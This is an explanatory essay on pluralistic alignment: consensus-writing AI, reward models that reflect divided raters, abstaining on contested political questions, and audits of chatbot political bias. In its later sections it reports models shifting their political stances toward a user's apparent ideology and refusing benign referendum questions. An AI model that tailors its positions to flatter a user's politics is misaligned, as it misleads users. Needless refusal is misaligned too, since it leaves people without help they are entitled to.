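The statements did depend on what people had written. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members rated their agreement with the resulting statement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. But choosing statements to please the least satisfied member made no clear difference compared with maximising average agreement. Bakker and colleagues suggest this is because the statements with the highest average agreement already took minority views into account.

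Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) added a second round for criticism and revision in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, predicts how each member of a group would rank many possible statements and uses a ranked voting rule to pick the winners. Members then cast their own votes on these statements and write criticisms of the top one. The system revises it, and the group votes again. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

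In each of 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues compared the system's statement with one written by a randomly chosen participant, whom they had trained as a mediator and promised a bonus for popular statements. Groups preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and wrote shorter statements, but the system's statements still received stronger agreement after the researchers accounted for length. Participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the sample. To check whether people simply preferred whatever they had worked on longer, the researchers compared revisions that used the criticisms with new statements that ignored them, and groups ranked the revisions higher.

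The system may still treat some participants unfairly. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, it gave minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers in the first round but too much weight after the criticisms. The essay also warns that predictions of people's rankings may be less accurate for those who struggle to explain their views or don't write in standard English. Real votes can correct some of these errors, but people can vote only on the statements the system selects. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, cautions that AI should support, not replace, the human relationships in democratic discussion.

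### Is endorsing a view the same as holding it?

A statement that nobody held when the system wrote it can gain supporters within minutes. Tessler and colleagues asked people whether they personally agreed with each statement, and someone who sincerely says yes has a good claim to hold the view, even if a system wrote it. People often adopt opinions from articles or party programmes written by others.

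A participant can also agree with a consensus statement without holding the view it expresses. The participant who wanted lower speed limits might accept the statement as the best the group could manage and still vote for lower limits the next day. Bakker and colleagues compared the model's statements with other group members' opinions, not with each participant's own, so the 65 percent figure doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. They also acknowledge that people may agree with a statement partly because it is well written.

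There is better evidence that some people did change their minds. Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their positions immediately before and after each session. Groups were less divided after working with the Habermas Machine, but not after members simply read one another's opinions. We could be more confident that participants held the view if they defended the statement a month later and accepted what followed from it.

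Even if their agreement lasts, five people can't endorse a statement on behalf of the millions who might later read it in an assistant's answer. A developer who wanted to use such statements would need to test them on a much larger and more representative group, where unanimous support is unlikely.

The number of statements matters too. If everyone endorses each statement, everyone endorses the whole set. Without unanimity, each statement may have broad support even though nobody endorses them all, which is the earlier problem with bundles.

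## Should an assistant carry several real viewpoints instead of one?

A mixture of viewpoints can avoid producing views that nobody holds, but only if it keeps each person's answers to different questions together. The comparisons that developers usually collect don't show which answers the same person would give, so a mixture learned from them can match public opinion on every question and still give most of its weight to a combination of answers that nobody holds.

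### Matching a population or adopting a viewpoint

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect a divided public. The first is to set out all the reasonable positions in a single answer, without taking a stance. The second, distributional pluralism, is to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of a country's adults support compulsory voting, the model argues for it in 60 percent of its replies to that question. The third, steerable pluralism, is to answer from a specified viewpoint, such as a school of political thought or a particular value.

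Distributional pluralism suits models that simulate a population, for example to try out survey questions. It fits a general assistant less well, because someone has to decide whose opinions the assistant should match. A harmful opinion held by 5 percent of those people would also appear in about one answer in twenty. Users would get different answers for no reason they could see. If opinion were split 60–40, two people who asked the same question would get opposite stances 48 percent of the time.

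Steerable pluralism avoids that randomness and works well for tasks such as writing assistance. But someone must decide which viewpoints to offer, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined viewpoints can hide differences among the people they are meant to represent.

### Reward models that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of weighted ones. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer that answer.

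Suppose sixty raters prefer answer A, which supports compulsory voting, and forty prefer answer B. A single reward model has to rank one higher. If it ranks A higher, it effectively predicts that everyone prefers A, an error of 0.4, or 0.16 when squared. Two reward models remove the error if the one favoring A has a weight of 0.6 and the one favoring B has a weight of 0.4. If 70 percent of raters also support a lower voting age, three reward models with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 can match both results. This works if only the first favors compulsory voting and only the first two favor the lower age.

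Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard, even for one question with known shares. An approximate set is much easier to find, because the number of models it needs depends on how much error we tolerate, not on the number of raters. Halpern and colleagues build their set one model at a time, training each new model on the errors the existing ones leave.

They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, against the best possible single reward model, which always picks the majority's answer. Sets of only two to four reward models had lower error on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six. The reward models in a set also ranked answers differently, so they weren't just copies of one another. One of the datasets used AI-generated scores instead of human raters, and the researchers did not go on to train assistants.

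A developer could train one assistant per reward model and either sample among them by weight or choose the one that best fits a user's stated preferences. However, Halpern and colleagues caution that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

Calibration on pairs also doesn't ensure that each reward model's top answer is some rater's first choice. Suppose half of the raters rank fines for non-voters first, a law without penalties second and no law third, while the other half have the reverse order. The raters then split evenly on every pair of answers. Suppose also that there are two equally weighted reward models. One ranks a law without penalties first, fines second and no law third, and the other has the reverse order. They also split evenly on every pair, so the set is perfectly calibrated. Yet the assistant would recommend a law without penalties half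 the time, though no rater ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from pairwise data how many people rank an answer highest.

### What pooled choices can't reveal

Pooled choices hide groups of raters because different mixes of people can produce the same totals. A 60–40 split for answer A can come from two firm camps, from a hundred undecided people, or from eighty people who pick A three quarters of the time and twenty who never do. We can't tell these cases apart by collecting more pooled choices.

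The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) illustrates the problem by simulating two groups with opposite preferences on five features of an answer. A single model fitted to their pooled choices gave almost no weight to any feature. It predicted the pooled results well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error within each group was about eight times as large. The paper therefore calls on researchers to disclose who is in each group, how accurate the model is for each group, how much the data leaves unsettled, and how much the results depend on the assumed mix of groups.

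Asking raters the same question twice helps show whether they hold different views or are just unsure, which pooled ratings hide. When choices split 60–40, two different raters disagree 48 percent of the time. Raters who see the same pair again would never reverse themselves if everyone were firm, but would do so 48 percent of the time if everyone were wavering in the same way. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that persistent disagreement equals the rate at which raters disagree with each other minus the rate at which they reverse themselves. If raters reversed themselves 24 percent of the time, half of the disagreement would be persistent.

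So two answers per rater can be enough, but only if the rater's underlying view stays the same, people with no preference are equally likely to pick either answer, and the second choice doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Letting raters say that they have no preference shows how many choices are forced, which repetition alone can't do. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data.

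In the small experiment described earlier, people agreed with their own past choices only about as often as different raters agree with each other. If that were also true of contested questions, a mixture of viewpoints would have little persistent disagreement to preserve, but people may hold firmer views on those questions.

Repeated comparisons measure how much raters differ, but they don't show how many camps there are or what each camp believes. Learning how strongly people feel can also take more than two answers. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied how to rank options by their average value to users. They found that halving the smallest gap the ranking must detect adds only a fixed number of repeats per user and task. Most datasets don't contain even a few repeats. In early 2024, the comparison site LM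 Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes were not necessarily on the same task.

### Finding types of rater

Another option is to ask raters to rank several answers. In the example with fines, full rankings would show that nobody puts a law without penalties first. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that rankings of three or more answers can identify raters' hidden preferences where comparisons between pairs can't. It uses a version of DPO that finds types of rater and trains a separate model for each.

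*MoPLEx* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for a common model of how people rank options. Each ranking must include at least four answers to identify two types, and at least six to identify three. In a synthetic test with three or four types, a method given only pairs of answers did no better than random guessing.

Developers can learn more if they record who made each choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a method that learns a few reward functions shared by everyone and describes each rater by how much weight they give to each function. One function might favour civic duty and another personal liberty, with most people giving some weight to both. Once the method has learned the shared functions, it needs only a few comparisons to estimate a new rater's weights.

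Carrying several real viewpoints works only if opinions have a simple enough structure. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, assume that each person prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal and that everyone measures closeness in the same way. They show that when each person makes few comparisons relative to the number of ways the options differ, even infinitely many people may reveal nothing about that shared measure. The measure can be recovered if the options vary along only a few dimensions. A left–right dispute about taxes might meet this condition, but a long list of unrelated questions probably wouldn't.

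Suitable data is also rare. *Whose Gold?* (2026) looked for datasets in which several identifiable people judged the same answers. PRISM identifies its participants but gives each conversation to only one of them, and the paper found no rater identities in HelpSteer2.

Some methods described as pluralistic don't look for groups and still produce one assistant for everyone. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets the strength of preferences vary across training examples, so that weak or ambiguous preferences count for less. On PRISM, this improved the average fit to demographic groups' choices, but the assistant could still express a view that no one holds.

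### Sampling an answer or sampling a person

Suppose a developer does know what each of the 13 raters from the earlier example thinks. The assistant could choose its stance on each question separately and at random, in proportion to the raters' opinions. It would then oppose compulsory voting, support a lower voting age, and support public funding of parties, each with probability 7/13. Or it could pick one rater at random and give all of that rater's answers.

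| Bundle | Raters who hold it | Chance if each answer is sampled separately | Chance if one rater is sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDD | 0 | 15.6% | 0% |
| DDD, RDR, RRD | 3 each | 13.4% each | 23.1% each |
| DDR, DRD, RRR | 1 each | 11.5% each | 7.7% each |
| DRR | 1 | 9.8% | 7.7% |

Both methods match the raters exactly on every question. Sampling a whole person can never produce RDD, the bundle that nobody holds, but sampling each answer separately makes it the most likely result.

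The assistant would also need to keep the same rater across conversations. If it picked a new one each time, a user who asked about the three policies in separate conversations would again get RDD 15.6 percent of the time.

Pairwise calibration doesn't solve this problem. If the raters judged the three policies separately, only one set of two reward models would match all the results exactly, with a weight of 7/13 on RDD and 6/13 on its opposite, DRR. That set would be perfectly calibrated on those comparisons, yet more than half of its weight would be on a bundle no rater holds. A method for finding the smallest adequate set would select it over the seven bundles that raters do hold.

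Comparing whole bundles would expose the error, because nine of the 13 raters prefer RDD to DRR, but the two reward models imply that only seven do. It would also capture conditional views, like that of the rater who supports a lower voting age only if voting is compulsory. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) makes a similar point about priorities such as proportionality and equal treatment. What such priorities require in one case can depend on what happens in others, so judging one case at a time may miss them.

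Sampling a whole person is hard because no rater has answered everything users ask. PRISM participants, for example, had at most six conversations each. A model would have to guess the rest of their opinions, and the more it guessed, the less the result would be a real person's view. Models that simulate survey respondents have so far been poor at this.

Sampling a type of rater requires less data about each person, but it still averages views within each type. If a method puts the nine holders of DDD, RDR and RRD into one type, the majority view within that type is RDD, which none of them holds. The other four raters would form a type around DRR. This grouping looks reasonable because every rater agrees with their own type's majority view on more questions than with the other's.

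Three other ways of dividing the raters into two types fit better than this one, matching 30 of their 39 answers instead of 27. In each, the larger type has eight members, only one of whom holds its majority view. All three fit equally well, so the data gives no reason to choose one over another, and each would produce a different pair of assistants.

Steering can produce a stereotype in the same way. Seven of the 13 raters oppose compulsory voting. If a user asks for the view of someone who opposes it, and the assistant gives those seven raters' majority answer on each question, it will oppose all three policies. But only one of the seven opposes all three, and the other six each support either a lower voting age or public funding.

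### What would show that a mixture is faithful

Most of these failures wouldn't show up in a test of overall accuracy. Wu and Bodhwani review what evidence each kind of claim needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Misleading sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers vary as a population's do | Survey results for a named population, including its smaller groups and rarer answers | Varied answers, or a match only on overall totals |
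| The assistant can adopt a group's viewpoint | Answers closer to that group's real answers than before steering | Any change in the expected direction |
| A learned type is a real constituency | The type reappears in new samples, predicts answers to new questions, and adds something that simpler information doesn't | Good predictions of raters' choices |

A good overall score can hide the loss of a minority view. In one example, 70 percent of a group choose the first answer, 20 percent the second and 10 percent the third. A model that gives these answers 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time misallocates only a tenth of its responses, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

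Steering should also barely change an assistant's answers on questions where groups hardly differ, because inventing a disagreement there is stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers who give a learned type a name, such as "traditional", check the label with people.

A developer also has to justify how it weights the viewpoints. If every viewpoint gets equal weight, splitting one into two similar versions increases its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. Near-duplicate answers have a similar effect on the Borda count.

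Even these tests apply mainly to one question at a time, so they could miss the problem with the reward models built around RDD and DRR.

### When the viewpoint is the user's own

The simplest way to ensure that a real person holds an assistant's view is to have the assistant adopt each user's own. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning each individual's preferences, because training on everyone's serves an "average user" who may not exist. That is a good argument for length or tone, which mainly affect the user. On compulsory voting, it would mean telling both supporters and opponents that they are right.

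*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to training assistants to share each group's values, such as those of techno-optimists, degrowth environmentalists or religious traditionalists. It argues that societies succeed or fail partly because of their values, so an assistant shouldn't adopt a value just because a group holds it. Someone would still have to decide which values count as aspirations, and people disagree about that too.

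Assistants already personalise some political answers without users asking. Researchers at Princeton University studied 160 US ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections. Participants installed a browser extension that put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured either party on a seven-point scale, without being told which answers drew on memory.

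According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was also larger than the difference between two answers without memory, by roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources.

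These results are preliminary and the effect is small, but a user who sees only their own answers has no way to notice it. Turning memory off may not remove all personalisation, because models often still have access to a user's name and approximate location.

Larger shifts occur when users make their politics obvious. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They gave some models short descriptions of invented users and asked for positions on a five-point scale. Every model with enough usable answers moved towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

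Wording alone also changed the answers. When the researchers replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" in otherwise identical questions, the seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9 percent of cases and the three closed models in 4.2 percent. Questions with a built-in political assumption usually moved answers further, by an average of 1.14 points compared with 0.74 for wording changes.

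Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this ideological mimicry. The shifts were probably larger than in the Princeton audit because these models were given clear political cues and often had to choose a position from a list, while ChatGPT mostly had to infer users' politics from past conversations. The researchers used single questions and invented users, so they couldn't measure how the effect develops over a long conversation.

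Mimicry differs from steerable pluralism, though the two may look alike, because a person who writes "illegal immigrants" hasn't asked for a conservative answer. The researchers also measured which way the answers moved, not whether they matched what liberals or conservatives think.

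## Should an assistant take no stance on contested questions?

An assistant that takes no stance on contested questions can't express a view of its own that nobody holds. But someone still has to decide when it should abstain and which positions it should mention, and those decisions combine people's judgments too. The assistant may also misreport who believes what.

### Three ways to abstain

An assistant can decline to answer, describe the dispute or set out the main positions. The table shows what each might look like if a user asks whether voting should be compulsory.

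| Form of abstention | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Declining | "I don't give opinions on political questions." |
| Describing the dispute | "People disagree partly about whether low turnout distorts government and partly about whether the state may force anyone to vote. Australia fines non-voters, while most democracies make voting optional." |
| Setting out the main positions | "Supporters of fines say that voting is a duty and that governments neglect groups who stay at home. Supporters of a law without penalties want the state to declare the duty but not enforce it. Opponents of any such law say that citizens have a right not to take part." |

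An assistant can describe a dispute without listing the camps, which avoids misstating how many there are. But a user who is trying to decide then learns little about the case for each side.

Sorensen and colleagues use the term "Overton pluralism" for setting out the main positions, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable to discuss. To measure it, we would need a list of the reasonable positions on a question and the share of them that an answer covers. The people who hold each position would be the best judges, since a supporter of fines can tell whether the answer gives the reasons that supporters have.

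Adding one sentence can turn such an answer back into a stance. If the sample answer ended by calling a law without penalties a sensible compromise, the assistant would be recommending a midpoint that perhaps few people support.

An assistant can sometimes avoid a bundle of stances that nobody holds by abstaining on some questions. In the earlier example, the majorities among the 13 raters produce RDD, which none of them holds. If the assistant abstains on any one of the three policies and sides with the majority on the other two, three raters share both of its remaining stances. With dozens of questions, it would have to abstain on most of them to get the same result.

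### What developers tell their assistants to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults, for example to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

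OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent rulebook for ChatGPT. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists rules that include "Assume an objective point of view", a default that users can override, and a requirement to present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum. No topic is off limits unless a separate safety rule applies. The latest changes OpenAI announced, on August 18, 2026, mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how the assistant describes its own abilities, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

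OpenAI distinguishes a helpful answer that takes no stance from a bare refusal. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company, Acme. In the approved answer, the assistant declines to give direct advice but offers to set out the case for and against buying. OpenAI marks it as a violation if the assistant says only that it isn't a licensed adviser and that the right choice depends on the user's circumstances.

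Developers also face political pressure to be neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Anthropic published a test of Claude's political neutrality that November, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke" AI (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*).

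The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* goes further and argues that Anthropic was bringing Claude into line with the government's demands. As evidence, it cites a training principle about respecting traditional values. But Anthropic says it has trained models on such principles since early 2024, more than a year before the order. The political climate may still have influenced Anthropic's decision to publish the results.

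A government that rewards neutrality also gets some say over what counts as neutral. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that pressure to make chatbots more conservative in order to please officials would fundamentally undermine trust. The assistant's stances would then be views that actual people hold, but those people would be the officials.

### Even-handed answers can still take sides

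*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, for example for essays in favour of a Democratic and a Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were helpful and had similar depth and strength of evidence. The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views.

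| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

An assistant can be even-handed without abstaining. It could score 100 percent for even-handedness by writing a fierce essay for whichever side the user chose. Every model acknowledged the other side in fewer than half of its answers, but many prompts asked for persuasive writing, where users may not want the other side included.

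The choice of grader also affects what counts as even-handed. GPT-5's grades matched Sonnet 4.5's on 92 percent of pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Under that standard, an assistant could improve its score by being evasive.

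Users also ask political questions without requesting a particular side. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen such questions, requesting answers of at most 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Its answers supported a national popular vote for president, higher taxes on rich people and a single public health insurer. These answers were one-sided, but many Americans on the left probably hold all three views.

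The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers and gave only left-leaning arguments in the rest. Even models marketed as conservative leaned left more often than right, so developers evidently can't count on a model to express the views they advertise. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, although Gab says it built the model on conservative principles.

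OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. The word limit could make a model's answer one-sided, but it can't fully explain the results, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words. When the Post asked each question five times, the balance of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

The Post's count of two sides is also a crude measure of Overton pluralism. An answer that gave the case for fines and the case against any voting law would count as presenting both sides, but it would leave out people who support a law without penalties.

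The Post took its questions from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who asked 10,000 Americans whether answers from older models seemed slanted. People preferred neutral answers, even over ones that matched their own party's position. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that when the researchers told a model to be neutral, users found its answers less biased and higher in quality. One such answer, about the death penalty, acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides.

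This fits the low ratings PRISM participants gave to refusals. People seem to much prefer an explanation of a disagreement to a refusal to discuss it. However, they may not notice when the explanation leaves out a position they have never heard of.

### Deciding what is contested

Before an assistant can abstain on contested questions, someone has to identify them. Suppose three reviewers agree that a question is contested if and only if informed people disagree about it and any disagreement comes from their values.

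| | Informed people disagree | Any disagreement comes from values | The question is contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second reviewer | yes | no | no |
| Third reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the developer follows the majority in the last column, the assistant will take a stance on a question that, according to the other two majorities, meets both conditions for abstaining. This is the discursive dilemma again, now applied to whether the assistant should take a stance at all. Developers may not use a panel like this, but they do collect opinions about their rules. OpenAI says it revised parts of the Model Spec in September 2025 using public input from a process it calls Collective Alignment.

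Counting supporters doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose a threshold. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, yet both OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against it in the Post's test. An assistant would support it if the developer treated a clear majority as settling the question, but would present both sides if the developer had it abstain whenever a sizeable minority disagreed.

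Gemini treats nearly everything as contested, which can make a position that hardly anyone holds look like one side of a normal political dispute. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments for both sides, including that expansion could strengthen the economy. No other model gave an argument for conquest.

A developer also has to decide which positions an assistant should present. Suppose the assistant lists every bundle that at least 10 percent of people hold. Among the 13 raters, only the three most popular bundles qualify, which leaves out four raters, or 31 percent. The result can also depend on how finely the developer divides opinion. If 12 percent of people oppose compulsory voting on religious grounds, they qualify as one group, but not if the developer splits them into two denominations of 6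 percent each.

A list of positions may also include one that nobody holds. If half of a country wants fines and the other half wants no law, an assistant might list a law without penalties as a third option to make the answer look complete. The claim that "some people argue" for it would then be false, but readers couldn't easily tell. They could check more easily if the assistant named a party, a country or a survey result.

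Balance can also mislead when a question is partly factual. If 95 percent of researchers agreed that fines raise turnout, an answer that gave both sides equal space would wrongly suggest an even split. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the survey of 10,000 Americans, told the Post that most political questions require people to take the facts and then add their values. An assistant could separate the two by stating what fines do to turnout and abstaining only on whether the state should impose them.

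### When abstaining has consequences

Declining to answer is the surest way for an assistant to avoid expressing a view no one holds, but it is often the least useful response. Gemini, for instance, refused nearly all the short Swiss referendum questions, which gave voters no help in understanding the proposals. In Anthropic's test, refusal rates ranged from nearly zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. An assistant that refuses one side's requests more often than the other's also favours a side.

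Caution can also have unintended political effects. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, asked models whether people should support or protest against various governments and leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) reports that many models refused to give an opinion, and they refused about as often for governments that restrict speech as for those that permit it.

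When models did answer, they were more likely to say that people should not protest against restrictive governments. According to the Oversight Board, they usually cited the legal and physical risks to protesters rather than approval of those governments. That may be sensible advice for one person, but if millions receive it, it could help the governments that punish protest most severely.

Abstaining is harder for an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Suppose a school asks an agent to buy a single textbook on elections, and every available book argues either for or against compulsory voting. The agent can describe the dispute to the school, but it must still either buy a book that takes a side or leave the pupils without a book. Similarly, when someone posts a call to boycott an election on an online forum, the forum's agent has to either remove the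 post or leave it up.

In such cases, the agent can ask the person in charge. Anthropic tells Claude to favour conventional behaviour as an agent and to raise concerns before starting a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. If the school then chooses the book, at least one real person holds the view behind the purchase. But an agent that asked about every value judgment would not be very useful, and one that always followed convention would favour existing practice.

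### Can an answer be neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that full political neutrality is impossible for AI but that developers can approximate it. An assistant has to choose which facts to mention, what to call things and which position to put first. Even giving each side equal space has different effects in different countries. In a discussion of compulsory voting, it presents an established law as an open question in Australia, while in the United States it gives a proposal for change the same standing as current practice.

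Schaul reports a related argument that taking the middle ground is still taking a position, and tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor, told the Post that neutrality is only one value among several, and that she worries more about harm to already vulnerable people. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy.

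Developers accept part of this criticism. Anthropic acknowledges that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" and says that where full neutrality isn't possible or desirable, it aims for judgments that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that ChatGPT's default should be as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let users personalise it, because people mean different things by "neutral". Personalisation brings back the problem of assistants telling each user what they already believe.

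Perfect neutrality may be impossible, but some answers are much more partial than others. The difference between Gemini and OpenAI's model in the Post's test was large, and readers could easily see it. Describing a disagreement also lets the assistant attribute each view to the people who hold it. Even if the wording slightly favours one side, both positions still belong to real people, who can object if the assistant misrepresents them.

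How well this works depends on how accurately assistants report other people's views. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave each model a passage about the party's position, but in some tests they removed it, made it vague or added a conflicting passage from another party. AI judges then checked whether the answers were accurate, impartial and suitably certain.

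In the German test, average scores fell from 97 percent with clear evidence to 86 percent with no evidence, 85 percent with vague evidence and 80 percent with contradictory evidence. One check for contradictory evidence was whether the model had merged two opposing stances into one. An answer that failed this check would attribute to a party a position that the party doesn't hold, and that perhaps nobody holds.

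The models also softened the parties' language, even when the evidence was clear. GPT-5.4 did this most. An assistant that takes no stance of its own might therefore still make a party's view seem milder than it is. For example, a party that demands fines for every non-voter might appear to favour only stronger encouragement to vote.
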